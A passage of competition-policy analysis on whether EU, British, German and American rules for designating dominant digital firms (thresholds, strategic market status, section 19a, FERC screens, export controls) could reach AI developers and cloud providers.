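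Some respondents also wanted to shorten the three-year look-back, which they thought too slow for AI. The Commission replied that the thresholds are right and that it can correct their mistakes case by case. The cloud investigations only partly support that reply. They show that the Commission can reach a company that does not meet the thresholds, but they took more than a year, and both companies had long led their market. An AI developer might have led for only a few months when the Commission began investigating.

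The quickest way to designate chatbots under the Act would be to read its virtual assistant category broadly. ICLE's paper reports that some legal scholars think the existing wording already covers AI agents, while others want an investigation into adding new categories. That investigation may take 18 months, and lawmakers would then have to amend the Act. The original Act took 21 months from the Commission's proposal in December 2020 to its adoption in September 2022. At the same pace, an investigation opened in January 2027 would produce a new category in about April 2030. Only the broad reading could affect the market as it is now, but it would still leave out models sold through an API.

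Campaigners have concentrated on cloud providers. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* welcomed the June findings and accused Amazon and Microsoft of locking in customers and shutting out competitors. For an AI developer that rents its computing power from these companies, their designation as gatekeepers could matter more than its own.

ICLE thinks the Act's whole framework suits AI badly. It argues that lawmakers had in mind a company that runs a platform, sells its own products on it and favours them over its rivals', and that the newer AI developers don't fit this description. Network effects are weaker for a model than for a social network, since one person's use of Claude does little for another's. ICLE also makes Goldstein and Salib's point that OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded against much richer companies. It therefore thinks adding AI to the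 list would not be enough, and would prefer a separate set of competition rules for AI. It also fears that early duties would discourage experiments with new kinds of product.

The argument applies better to the Act's duties than to its test for gatekeepers. Many of the duties address practices that authorities had already encountered at Google, Apple or Amazon. But none of the test's three conditions requires a company to own several layers or to compete with its business users. Ownership of connected businesses is only one factor the Commission may weigh when a company falls below the numerical thresholds. AI developers are also no longer pure newcomers. Anthropic, for example, competes with its own API customers through Claude Code, which is the kind of double role the Act was meant to address.

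ICLE concedes that the Act's logic favours covering new AI companies, because lawmakers wrote it in the belief that ordinary competition law arrives too late. It concludes that the challenge is "to act early, but not too early". The Act's lighter regime for companies that are not yet entrenched seems designed for that situation. But the Commission can use this regime only for services on the Act's list, so it could apply to ChatGPT as an assistant but not to the underlying model, which many other products also use.

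## How do the British and German tests treat the same companies?

Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company for any "digital activity", not just for services on a list. The term covers providing a service over the internet, supplying digital content, or doing anything else for the purposes of either. Selling API access to Claude and renting out accelerators are both services over the internet, and an open-weight model that people download is digital content. Nvidia's chips are a harder case because the CMA would have to argue that selling hardware is done for the purposes of an internet service, though Nvidia's CUDA software is plainly digital content.

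### The test for strategic market status

The CMA can give a company strategic market status (SMS) in an activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The activity must also have a link to the United Kingdom. A significant number of British users is enough, so any frontier developer would meet this requirement.

To decide whether market power is entrenched, the CMA must look at least five years ahead and consider what would probably happen without a designation. A company has strategic significance if it meets any one of four conditions:

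- It has reached a significant size or scale in the activity.
- A significant number of other businesses use its service in their own work.
- Its position would let it extend its market power to a range of other activities.
- Its position lets it determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave.

The company's group must also have had turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide, or more than £1 billion in the UK, in the latest 12 months or the 12 months before that. Unlike the EU's Digital Markets Act, the British law does not accept a high market value instead. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was well short of the worldwide threshold. But because the British law does not look back three years, a developer whose sales multiply can pass a threshold within a year.

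The Act sets no user threshold and creates no presumption, so companies don't have to report themselves and the CMA has to make its case each time. The CMA has nine months to do this. If it misses the deadline and has no ground for an extension, the law treats it as having decided against designation.

The CMA also decides what counts as a single activity, and may group several together if they have similar purposes or if customers can use them together for a specific purpose. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The UK's New Digital Markets Regime* (2024) warns that this could let the CMA indirectly designate activities in which a company has no substantial and entrenched power.

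For a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, the five-year assessment would be the main difficulty. Thousands of businesses build on these companies' models, which should be enough for strategic significance, but entrenchment would be harder to show. When the CMA designated Google's search service, it could point out that no traditional rival had grown materially relative to Google for at least fifteen years. Anthropic's share of business spending on model access passed half only in 2026. The CMA could still argue that a developer's revenue, data and chips will keep it ahead, but that argument would rest almost entirely on forecasts.

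### Google's search service and Gemini

The Google case is the CMA's most detailed attempt so far to decide where an existing service ends and an AI product begins. *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) found that Google handled more than 90 per cent of general search queries in the UK. The CMA included two AI features in the designation, AI Overviews (the generated summaries above the search results) and AI Mode (a tab that answers questions in conversation). Google agreed that both were part of search.

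The CMA left out the Gemini assistant, Google's separate chatbot. Gemini runs a Google search for only a minority of prompts, and then combines the results with other material to write its answer. The CMA reasoned that in those cases Gemini is itself a user of Google Search.

The evidence on how people used AI assistants was mixed. In a survey the CMA commissioned, 5 to 9 per cent of consumers frequently or mostly used an assistant for simple searches, such as finding a product to buy. Queries of all kinds to the main assistants, including ChatGPT, totalled 5 to 10 per cent of the number Google Search received, and Gemini's totalled less than 1 per cent.

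Counting queries probably understates the competition from AI assistants, though. The CMA's research found that people used assistants for tasks that would otherwise have taken several searches, so one prompt may replace four or five queries. The CMA accepted that prompts and queries are not directly comparable.

The CMA promised a public consultation before adding Gemini. Google wanted it to reconsider adding Gemini only if the main facts changed, for instance if Gemini shared its branding and access with Search and became the leading assistant. The CMA refused to commit to such a list. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which responded to the consultation, had noted that Google could change several of these factors itself whenever it wanted.

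Even then, the CMA could add only Gemini's use for search. A designation for AI assistants in general would require a separate investigation. But the CMA can already impose rules that affect Gemini if Google uses its power in search to favour the assistant.

Eleven months after the decision, in September 2026, the CMA described assistants differently. It proposed that Google offer users of Android phones and the Chrome browser a choice of search service, with AI assistants among the options, because people were "increasingly using" them for search. OpenAI wants the criteria to admit more assistants, and Google is contesting the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). The search company DuckDuckGo fears that the way places are allocated could favour large AI apps. So far the British regime has treated OpenAI as a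 challenger that needs access to Google's users.

### The cloud decision of March 2026

The Act allowed the CMA to investigate the two largest cloud providers, Microsoft and Amazon. In July 2025 the CMA's cloud inquiry found that both held significant market power and recommended that the CMA give priority to SMS investigations of them.

The CMA's board decided instead to rely on voluntary changes by the two companies and to investigate Microsoft's business software, as the CMA announced on 31 March in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

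The changes deal with two of the obstacles that the inquiry had found:

- **Data-transfer fees.** Customers who leave for another cloud, or move just one service, pay nothing to take their data out. They have 180 days to do it, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. Those who use two clouds at once pay no more than the transfer costs the provider.
- **Interoperability.** Amazon and Microsoft will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, follow the EU's technical standards in Britain too, and give rivals and customers a clear way to request technical information or features.

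The companies put the terms on fees into their British contracts, so a customer could presumably enforce them in court. But the CMA can't fine anyone for breaking the terms, and the terms don't address the shortage of accelerators.

The board never said that Amazon or Microsoft would fail the SMS test. It prioritised a software case, which it thought was the fastest route to results because Microsoft had made no material progress on the higher prices that Amazon and Google pay to license its software. The voluntary changes did not address this obstacle. The board also wanted to act while AI was being built into office software, and the government had asked it to use its powers flexibly and in support of growth.

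This is a good argument for investigating Microsoft's software, but a weaker one for leaving out Amazon, which has no comparable software business and so faces no investigation. The CMA's cloud inquiry had lasted 21 months, and much of its evidence would have carried over to an SMS case.

The London law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), calls the decision a surprise and expects it to raise questions about whether the CMA is under-using its new powers. Mark Boost, who runs the small British cloud provider Civo, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS regime would have no real impact. Civo would gain from tougher rules for its largest rivals, but his point about enforcement is fair. Steptoe is more sympathetic to the decision, which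 it sees as typical of the CMA's recent preference for negotiated outcomes, and notes that cloud has no single monopoly supplier.

In its six-month review in October 2026, the CMA reported that the companies had begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's, and had removed the fees for customers who switch providers. It wanted them to do more, particularly on how customers control access to systems that run on several clouds. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on this and on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines.

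A Microsoft spokesperson welcomed the CMA's "acknowledgement" that the company's position in cloud does not justify designation, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA had said it was keeping a full SMS investigation under review, not that designation was unjustified.

### Microsoft's software, with Copilot inside

The CMA opened its software investigation on 14 May 2026. On 16 October it proposed to designate Microsoft as having SMS in a group of five activities: its PC operating system, office software, security software, server operating system and database software. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use these products. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. If it confirms the proposal, Microsoft will be the third company with SMS, after Google (search and its mobile platform) and Apple (its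 mobile platform).

Microsoft objects to the grouping, arguing in its response to the CMA that the five activities serve different purposes and customers, and that many organisations buy them from different suppliers. ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), from an American technology think tank, also finds the category too broad. The CMA met part of this objection by assessing each activity separately before assessing the group. It provisionally found substantial and entrenched market power in all five, so the back door that the Kluwer blog worried about is less of a concern here.

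The proposed designation includes Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft had argued that Copilot is a separate "AI layer", according to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), but the CMA treated it as part of the office software. The CMA found no clear and convincing evidence that AI would remove Microsoft's power within five years. It thinks Microsoft is well placed to benefit from AI, since more than twice as many British organisations use Microsoft 365 Copilot as use any alternative. It expects AI to strengthen Microsoft's position in office software.

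So the CMA would cover Copilot but not Gemini, though the two do much the same things, because Copilot is more closely tied to a product in which its owner already has market power. A developer with no such product would not be covered, and may even benefit. In June 2026, an anonymous provider of AI services told the CMA that it supported the investigation, and pointed out that many Microsoft licences include free access to Copilot's chat. The CMA is considering measures that include equal treatment for rival AI tools within Microsoft's software, and fair licence prices whichever cloud the customer uses.

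The second of these would reach the cloud market without designating any cloud service. The CMA proposes to treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity" that Microsoft can distort through its power in software. That could help Amazon and Google considerably, but it will take time. ITPro's *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* quotes a complaint from the trade association CCIA, whose members include both companies, that the CMA has set no firm timetable for acting on licences. The communications regulator Ofcom began the first British study of the cloud market in October 2022, and four years later no British authority had imposed a binding duty on a cloud provider.

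### Germany's test of the whole company

German law assesses the company first and its individual services later. Since January 2021, section 19a of the German Competition Act has allowed the Bundeskartellamt, the federal competition authority, to declare that a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets". The company must be active to a significant extent on multi-sided markets or networks. A multi-sided market connects groups that want to reach each other, such as shoppers and sellers on a marketplace.

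The law names five factors for the authority to weigh:

- a dominant position on one or more markets;
- financial strength or access to other resources;
- vertical integration and activity on related markets;
- access to data that matters for competition;
- the importance of its activities for other companies' access to suppliers and customers, and its resulting influence over their business.

A company need not meet all five of these factors, and it can be designated without being dominant. The law sets no numerical thresholds for them. Amazon challenged its designation, but the Federal Court of Justice upheld it in 2024 and held that the authority did not have to show a concrete danger to competition.

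Between December 2021 and September 2024, the Bundeskartellamt made this finding for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The finding lets the authority forbid particular practices by a further order, but imposes no duties by itself. If the company offers a justification for a practice, it has to prove it. One listed practice that is highly relevant to AI is hindering competitors in a market where the company isn't dominant but could expand quickly, for example by tying a new product to an established one. The authority could use this against a company whose office suite automatically switches on the company's AI assistant, and it wouldn't first have to decide whether the assistant is part of the suite. *Shaping Competition in the Digital Age* (2026), another response to the CMA's consultation, uses the German decision about Microsoft as a comparison.

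The German approach suits an integrated group such as Google. Google trails Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services, and Anthropic and OpenAI in business spending on models, so a test of either market would probably find no dominance. But Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising income, train it on its own chips, put it on Android phones and rent computers to its rivals. Several of the German factors cover this combination.

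The German test's weakness is that its factors fit almost any very large technology group and don't show where the group's power lies. Alphabet was designated almost a year before ChatGPT came out, so its status is not evidence about AI. To act on Gemini, the regulator would still have to examine the market for assistants when choosing what to forbid. The British rule on grouping could in principle produce something similar by treating Google's cloud, models and assistant as one activity, but the CMA would then have to show entrenched market power in that combined activity.

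A company active only in AI models is much harder to designate under section 19a. OpenAI is the better candidate because ChatGPT now connects users with other companies' apps, which makes it look like a multi-sided market, and because OpenAI also has a search service and an API. The authority could also cite OpenAI's wealth and its hundreds of millions of users. But the authority would still have to argue that OpenAI matters across several markets, not just that it leads in chatbots.

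Anthropic might not meet the opening condition, because a developer that sells tokens to businesses has customers on only one side. The best argument for covering it would be the fifth factor, since software companies that build on Claude need it to serve their own customers. But the authority would first have to show that Anthropic operates a multi-sided market or a network. Nvidia could fall outside the test for the same reason, unless the authority treated CUDA as a network that connects programmers with the owners of Nvidia's chips.

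### Opposite first steps on the same two clouds

The European Commission and Britain's CMA had similar evidence that customers were locked in to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, though the CMA published more detailed evidence. Yet the Commission moved towards designating both clouds as gatekeepers, while the CMA chose to negotiate.

The laws explain part of the difference. An EU designation automatically imposes a set of duties, so designating cloud providers is itself a way to change how they behave. In Britain, designation only allows the CMA to impose rules, which it must design and consult on one by one. Its board could reasonably doubt that this would quickly improve on what the companies were already offering. When choosing cases, the CMA also considers the government's growth policy and whether action abroad might solve the problem in Britain.

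EU action solved some of the problem. Microsoft capped its transfer fees for customers using several clouds to comply with the EU's Data Act, and applied the cap in Britain as well. Amazon and Microsoft also agreed to apply European technical standards in Britain. Britain's gentler approach therefore relied on the EU's firmer rules, and it's hard to know what the two companies would have offered without them.

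The same evidence of market power can thus lead to a designation or to a negotiation, depending on what a designation triggers and how much choice the authority has over whether to designate. Neither first step was final. The CMA was due to publish its next review of the two companies' progress in spring 2027.

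## What can United States authorities reach without a designation law?

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Digital Markets Act or Britain's strategic market status regime. Congress came closest with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which a Senate committee approved in 2022 but which never became law. But since the nineteenth century, American legislatures have regulated private companies that held no government franchise, and two federal regulators have sorted companies by market power for decades.

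### Grain elevators and milk

In the early 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way to the east coast. Fourteen giant warehouses, called elevators, stored it there. Nine firms controlled them, and each January they published the storage prices they had agreed on. In 1871 Illinois capped the price at two cents a bushel for the first 30 days. It also required elevator operators in cities of at least 100,000 people to get a licence. Munn & Scott, which had built its elevator with its own money, charged more than the cap and didn't apply for a licence, and a court fined it $100.

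The U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) upheld an Illinois law capping what grain elevators could charge. Chief Justice Waite wrote that the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed, which could make them a "virtual" monopoly. He thought the business had acquired its public character "by the facts", whatever the statute said about it. He relied on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who wrote that a wharf owner could normally charge what he liked but had to charge reasonable rates if every ship had to use his wharf. Hale applied this rule whether the monopoly existed because the king had licensed no other wharf or because the port simply didn't have one.

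The nine firms in *Munn* agreed on their prices, which made them a cartel, so the case alone would be a poor precedent for AI developers, who compete on price. But the Supreme Court later dropped any requirement that a business be a monopoly before a state could regulate its prices. In 1933 New York's Milk Control Board fixed the shop price of milk at nine cents a quart, to stop price-cutting that was ruining farmers. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, and a court convicted him. He argued that a state could fix prices only for businesses such as public utilities, monopolies and holders of a public franchise.

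In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the milk trade was none of these things but upheld Nebbia's conviction by five votes to four. It noted that Munn and Scott had held no franchise, and that it had once approved price caps on grain elevators in North Dakota, where about 600 of them competed along a single railway line. The Court held that the kinds of business a state may regulate for the public's benefit do not form a fixed list, and that a state may control prices if its method is not arbitrary and is reasonably related to a proper purpose.

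Under *Nebbia*, a legislature doesn't have to prove market power before it regulates a private business, and several states have passed AI safety laws without trying to show it. Congress could impose duties on OpenAI or Amazon Web Services in the same way, subject to other constitutional limits such as free speech. But *Nebbia* concerns the power of legislatures and gives federal agencies no new authority.

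### How AT&T stopped being dominant

Where Congress has put an industry under a regulator, the regulator can decide how strictly to treat each company based on the company's market power. Interstate telephone companies have been under the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) since 1934. They are common carriers, so they must serve everyone who asks, on reasonable terms. In the 1980s the FCC divided long-distance companies into dominant carriers, which it regulated closely, and non-dominant ones, which it mostly left alone.

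California's utilities commission made the same distinction for calls within the state. In 1984 it classed AT&T, which then had roughly 95 per cent of the market, as dominant and kept it under traditional profit regulation (CPUC, 1997). It reasoned that a dominant carrier could extract monopoly profits or cut prices to drive out competitors, while smaller carriers could do neither.

In 1995 the FCC reclassified AT&T as non-dominant. When it rejected a later petition against the decision, it explained that AT&T no longer had individual market power in domestic interstate long-distance calls as a whole. It held that evidence of AT&T, MCI and Sprint raising their basic rates in lockstep didn't show that AT&T could raise prices on its own. After the reclassification, AT&T's services were no longer subject to price caps. In October 1996, FCC (1996) ended the requirement that non-dominant long-distance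 carriers file their domestic price lists with the agency.

The AT&T decision is a useful precedent for AI because it allows a company to stop being classed as dominant once its position weakens. Its treatment of lockstep pricing is a concern, however, because three frontier developers that followed each other's price rises could all avoid being found dominant under a test of individual market power.

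### Two screens for electricity sellers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity, which generators and utilities sell to companies that resell it. The Federal Power Act requires wholesale prices to be just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory (FERC, 2024). A seller may charge market prices only if it shows that it lacks market power or has mitigated it. Larger sellers generally have to show this again every three years.

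FERC looks first at what a seller has left to sell, which it calls uncommitted capacity. This is the output of the seller's plants plus what it has bought from others, minus long-term sales, emergency reserves and what its own retail customers need. FERC (2007) applies two tests, or screens, to that figure:

- **Pivotal supplier.** The seller fails if buyers could not meet their needs at the yearly peak without it.
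- **Market share.** The seller fails if it has 20 per cent or more of all uncommitted capacity in any of the four seasons.

The 2007 order includes an invented example. A seller has 19,500 megawatts (MW) of plants and buys another 500. It has sold 1,000 on long contracts, holds 2,160 in reserve and needs 16,500 for its own customers at the peak. That leaves

19,500 + 500 − 1,000 − 2,160 − 16,500 = 340 MW.

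Its competitors have 9,500 MW to spare and wholesale buyers need only 1,500, so the seller easily passes the pivotal supplier screen. But its own customers use much less power at other times, which frees more of its capacity for sale. Its results on the market share screen are worse:

| Season | Seller's uncommitted capacity (MW) | Everyone's (MW) | Seller's share, per cent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
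| 1 | 2,000 | 12,200 | 16.4 | Pass |
| 2 | 4,680 | 14,980 | 31.2 | Fail |
| 3 | 4,140 | 13,340 | 31.0 | Fail |
| 4 | 2,500 | 12,100 | 20.7 | Fail |

If a seller fails either screen, FERC presumes that it has market power. The seller can respond with a fuller economic study, which counts the rivals able to deliver power at no more than 5 per cent above the market price. If the study doesn't persuade FERC, or the seller concedes, FERC restricts the seller's prices in that market only. The default cap for sales of up to a week is the extra cost of producing the power plus 10 per cent.

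FERC's 20 per cent threshold is far below the 50 per cent at which EU law presumes dominance. FERC can set a low threshold because failing a screen only shifts the burden of proof. Utilities complained that failing had a much greater effect in practice, since many sellers accepted price caps to avoid the cost of a full study. They also called the share screen "fatally flawed" because it ignores demand. FERC's own example partly supports this criticism, since competitors still had 10,300 MW to spare in the season when the seller's share was 31.2 per cent. FERC kept the screen because the other one examines only the yearly peak, when a seller may have little left to sell.

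FERC has since relied less on the screens. Its *Refinements to Horizontal Market Power Analysis* (2019) excused sellers in most organised regional markets from filing them, because monitors there already watch for sellers using market power and correct those sellers' bids.

The idea of uncommitted capacity would carry over well to the rental of AI accelerators. An authority could exclude the chips that Google uses for Gemini, just as FERC excludes the power a utility needs for its own customers. It could also exclude the capacity that Anthropic has reserved for years ahead. The pivotal supplier screen would work less well in a shortage. Suppose customers want 100 units of capacity and four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 5 units free, or 95 in total. Buyers need all four, so even the supplier with 5 units fails the screen. That result fairly reflects its bargaining power, but the screen wouldn't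 help an authority tell the suppliers apart.

FERC also has information that no AI regulator has, because sellers must report their plants, contracts and owners. Under FERC's *Market power analysis required*, a seller that calls an investor passive must confirm that the investor's rights don't give it control. A similar rule for AI would have required Anthropic to explain what Amazon and Google can do with their non-voting shares.

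### What Congress has not delegated

Congress gave the FCC authority over telephone carriers and FERC authority over wholesale power sellers, and it required those companies' prices to be reasonable. The agencies therefore never had to find that a company had market power before regulating it. They used market power tests only to decide which companies they could regulate less strictly.

No statute gives any agency similar authority over AI models or cloud computing, and an agency would have trouble applying an older statute to them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The Court also expects Congress to speak clearly when it lets an agency decide a matter of great economic importance. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to treat internet providers as common carriers, although those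 companies are much closer to what the FCC has traditionally regulated than OpenAI is.

Antitrust law covers nearly every industry, so the agencies that enforce it don't need new authority from Congress, but they must show misconduct. Under the standard test, from *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a company breaks the law if it has monopoly power and has wilfully acquired or maintained it, as distinct from growing through a "superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". If programmers buy Claude because they think it writes the best code, Anthropic could lawfully take 90 per cent of the market for AI coding tools.

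This is a particular problem if a market tends towards one winner. The lawyer McNish argues in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* that a company that controls a natural monopoly doesn't need to misbehave to stay ahead. Rules against bad conduct will then either miss it or forbid things that are harmless elsewhere. McNish's example is the lawsuits over which apps Apple and Google allow in their app stores. It is hard to say why their choices are worse than Costco choosing what to stock, unless one first decides that app stores tend towards monopoly.

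Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks enforcers could do more with the law they have. In *Antitrust for the AI Era*, Kanter (2026) criticises the habit of defining a market, calculating a share and then looking for conduct on a standard list. He would first ask where a company's power comes from, what makes it last and how the company has fought off threats to it, and then apply the legal test.

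Kanter also cites recent appeals court rulings that help claimants. In a 2024 case against Duke Energy, the court held that judges must consider a company's alleged scheme as a whole, even if each part would be lawful alone. An AI developer could use that ruling against a cloud provider that delivered its chips late, raised its prices and steered its customers to the provider's own model. The developer would still have to prove monopoly power, which would be hard given the cloud companies' market shares.

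### The FTC's inquiries and the Google case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can order companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. In January 2025 its staff published a report on the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity and shares of revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a right to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services.

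FTC staff warned in a report that deals between cloud companies and AI developers could make computing power and engineers harder for other developers to get, and make it costlier for the partnered developers to switch clouds. The deals could also give the cloud companies confidential information about their partners. But the staff accused nobody of breaking the law, and the report imposed no duties. It is also dated, since OpenAI now rents from several of Microsoft's competitors too.

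The FTC's investigation of Microsoft could have larger consequences. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the agency had opened a broad inquiry covering cloud services, software licences and AI. The inquiry continued under the Trump administration. In early 2026 the agency was questioning competitors about Microsoft's licensing practices but had not brought a case. Britain's CMA was looking at much the same practices, but unlike the CMA, the FTC had no deadline.

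The case against Google's search business has gone furthest. The Justice Department sued in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make Google the default. In his September 2025 remedies decision, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and banned exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app.

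The order covers Gemini, although nobody had proved that Google had market power in AI assistants, because the judge did not want Google to repeat in generative AI the methods it had used in search. That makes the order broader than the CMA's designation of Google's search service, which excludes the Gemini assistant. Google can still pay for placement as long as the deal isn't exclusive, so a rival assistant may still have to outbid it. Google appealed in January 2026, more than five years after the case began, and the Justice Department appealed in February, leaving the appeals court to decide the order's final form.

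The Google order also depends on an earlier violation in a neighbouring market. A judge could not have imposed a similar order on OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither has an older monopoly to base it on.

### Two models withdrawn overnight

In June 2026 the government took only hours to stop Anthropic from selling its two most capable models, and it did so without examining any market. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter under export-control law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

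An American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety restrictions, which could expose the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the company was apparently Amazon, which is both a rival and a supplier of Anthropic. There is no evidence that Amazon had a commercial motive. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

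On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. It then relaxed the controls, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted.

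The legal basis for the letter to Anthropic was weak. In three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department had held that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which implies that it didn't already have that power. The letter also cited rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

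An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the system is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly settled the system's details in August and did not publish them.

The June episode shows that the government can single out an AI developer without a market-power test when it is worried about danger. Officials chose Anthropic because of what its models could do, and a developer with 1 per cent of the market could have received the same letter. Market power would have been a poor guide, since a small company's model can be as useful to a hacker as a large company's.

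Export controls, however, can only stop a company from supplying someone. They couldn't make Anthropic serve a competitor on equal terms or make Google deliver chips on time, which is the aim of most proposals about market power. The government also sent the letters without publishing criteria. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found it unclear why the government had chosen Anthropic over other developers, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company, which the Department of War had named a supply-chain risk in February. A law with a stated test would let a company see why it was chosen and challenge the decision, though the test could just as well be based on a model's capabilities as on market power.

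The shutdown may also have given competition authorities an unusually long outage to study. For more than two weeks, customers of Fable 5 had to use an older Claude model, buy from a competitor or wait.

### Should AI companies be common carriers?

Treating AI companies as common carriers or utilities would solve antitrust law's biggest problem, because the duties would apply without proof of misconduct. Narechania and Sitaraman think rules set in advance would also help innovation, because a start-up will invest more in a product built on someone else's model if it knows that the model's owner can't cut it off or favour its own version. Besides prices, they worry that a few companies that control AI could gain great influence over politics and what people read, and that a country that depends on one supplier is in trouble if that supplier fails. They also propose government-run AI services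 as an alternative to private ones.

McNish's version of the argument is narrower and, for AI models, less favourable. He would regulate a single asset or service instead of a whole company, and only if it has all of the following:

- economies of scale or network effects that don't run out;
- little difference between competing products;
- a clean separation from the rest of the business;
- a long enough record of looking like a natural monopoly;
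- a public purpose important enough to justify the risks of regulation.

A frontier model arguably meets the first condition because it is expensive to train. A model sold through an API is also fairly easy to separate from the apps built on it. But models fail on product differences and length of record, because customers have strong preferences between Claude and ChatGPT and Anthropic's lead in business spending is recent. Cloud computing has a longer record, but it has several large suppliers, and each new customer needs more machines. Google's index of the web, which McNish uses as an example, is a better candidate than either.

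Price regulation would be especially awkward for models. The developer in the earlier example spends $1,000 million on training and then $5 million on every billion queries. If a regulator borrowed FERC's short-term cap of extra cost plus 10 per cent, the developer could charge $5.5 million per billion queries. On 100 billion queries, it would earn $50 million above its running costs, a twentieth of its training cost. A cap that covered training would have to be about $15 million per billion queries, but if the developer could pass on its whole training budget, it would have little reason to control it.

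A duty to serve everyone would also conflict with safety. It would have forbidden Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, and in June the government ordered the company to turn customers away. A carriage law would need an exception for dangerous capabilities, which a developer could use as a pretext for refusing a competitor. Free speech is another obstacle. If courts decide that the First Amendment protects a model's answers, developers will argue that the government can't force them to produce answers for everyone.

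Requiring equal treatment without controlling prices avoids some of these problems. FERC requires electricity sellers that own transmission lines to let competitors use them on published terms, and Congress could impose a similar rule on cloud companies that also develop models. That rule would fit Google and Amazon well. It would do less for customers of Anthropic and OpenAI, who can already buy most of those developers' models, unless it also covered the speed and quality of the service.

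## Would thresholds for users, revenue or training compute catch the same companies?

A legislature can avoid arguments about market power by writing a numerical threshold into the law. Several laws that apply to AI companies already use such thresholds. Lawmakers wrote these laws more to address dangerous models, harmful platforms and bank failures than to protect competition, so the thresholds are unlikely to pick out exactly the companies with market power.

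### Training compute

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they could do harm on a large scale. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers must test these models for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the official text, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training text:

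operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An Nvidia H100 chip does at most about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 chips would pass the threshold in 29 days. The computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s, could have passed it in four hours.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability when the law took effect. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

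A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2024, close to the 24 in Epoch AI's database. Its median forecast is 77 by the end of 2026, with a range of 51 to 119, and 165 by the end of 2028. For 10²⁶ operations, it forecasts 24 models by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore offset about two years of growth in the number of models covered. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026.

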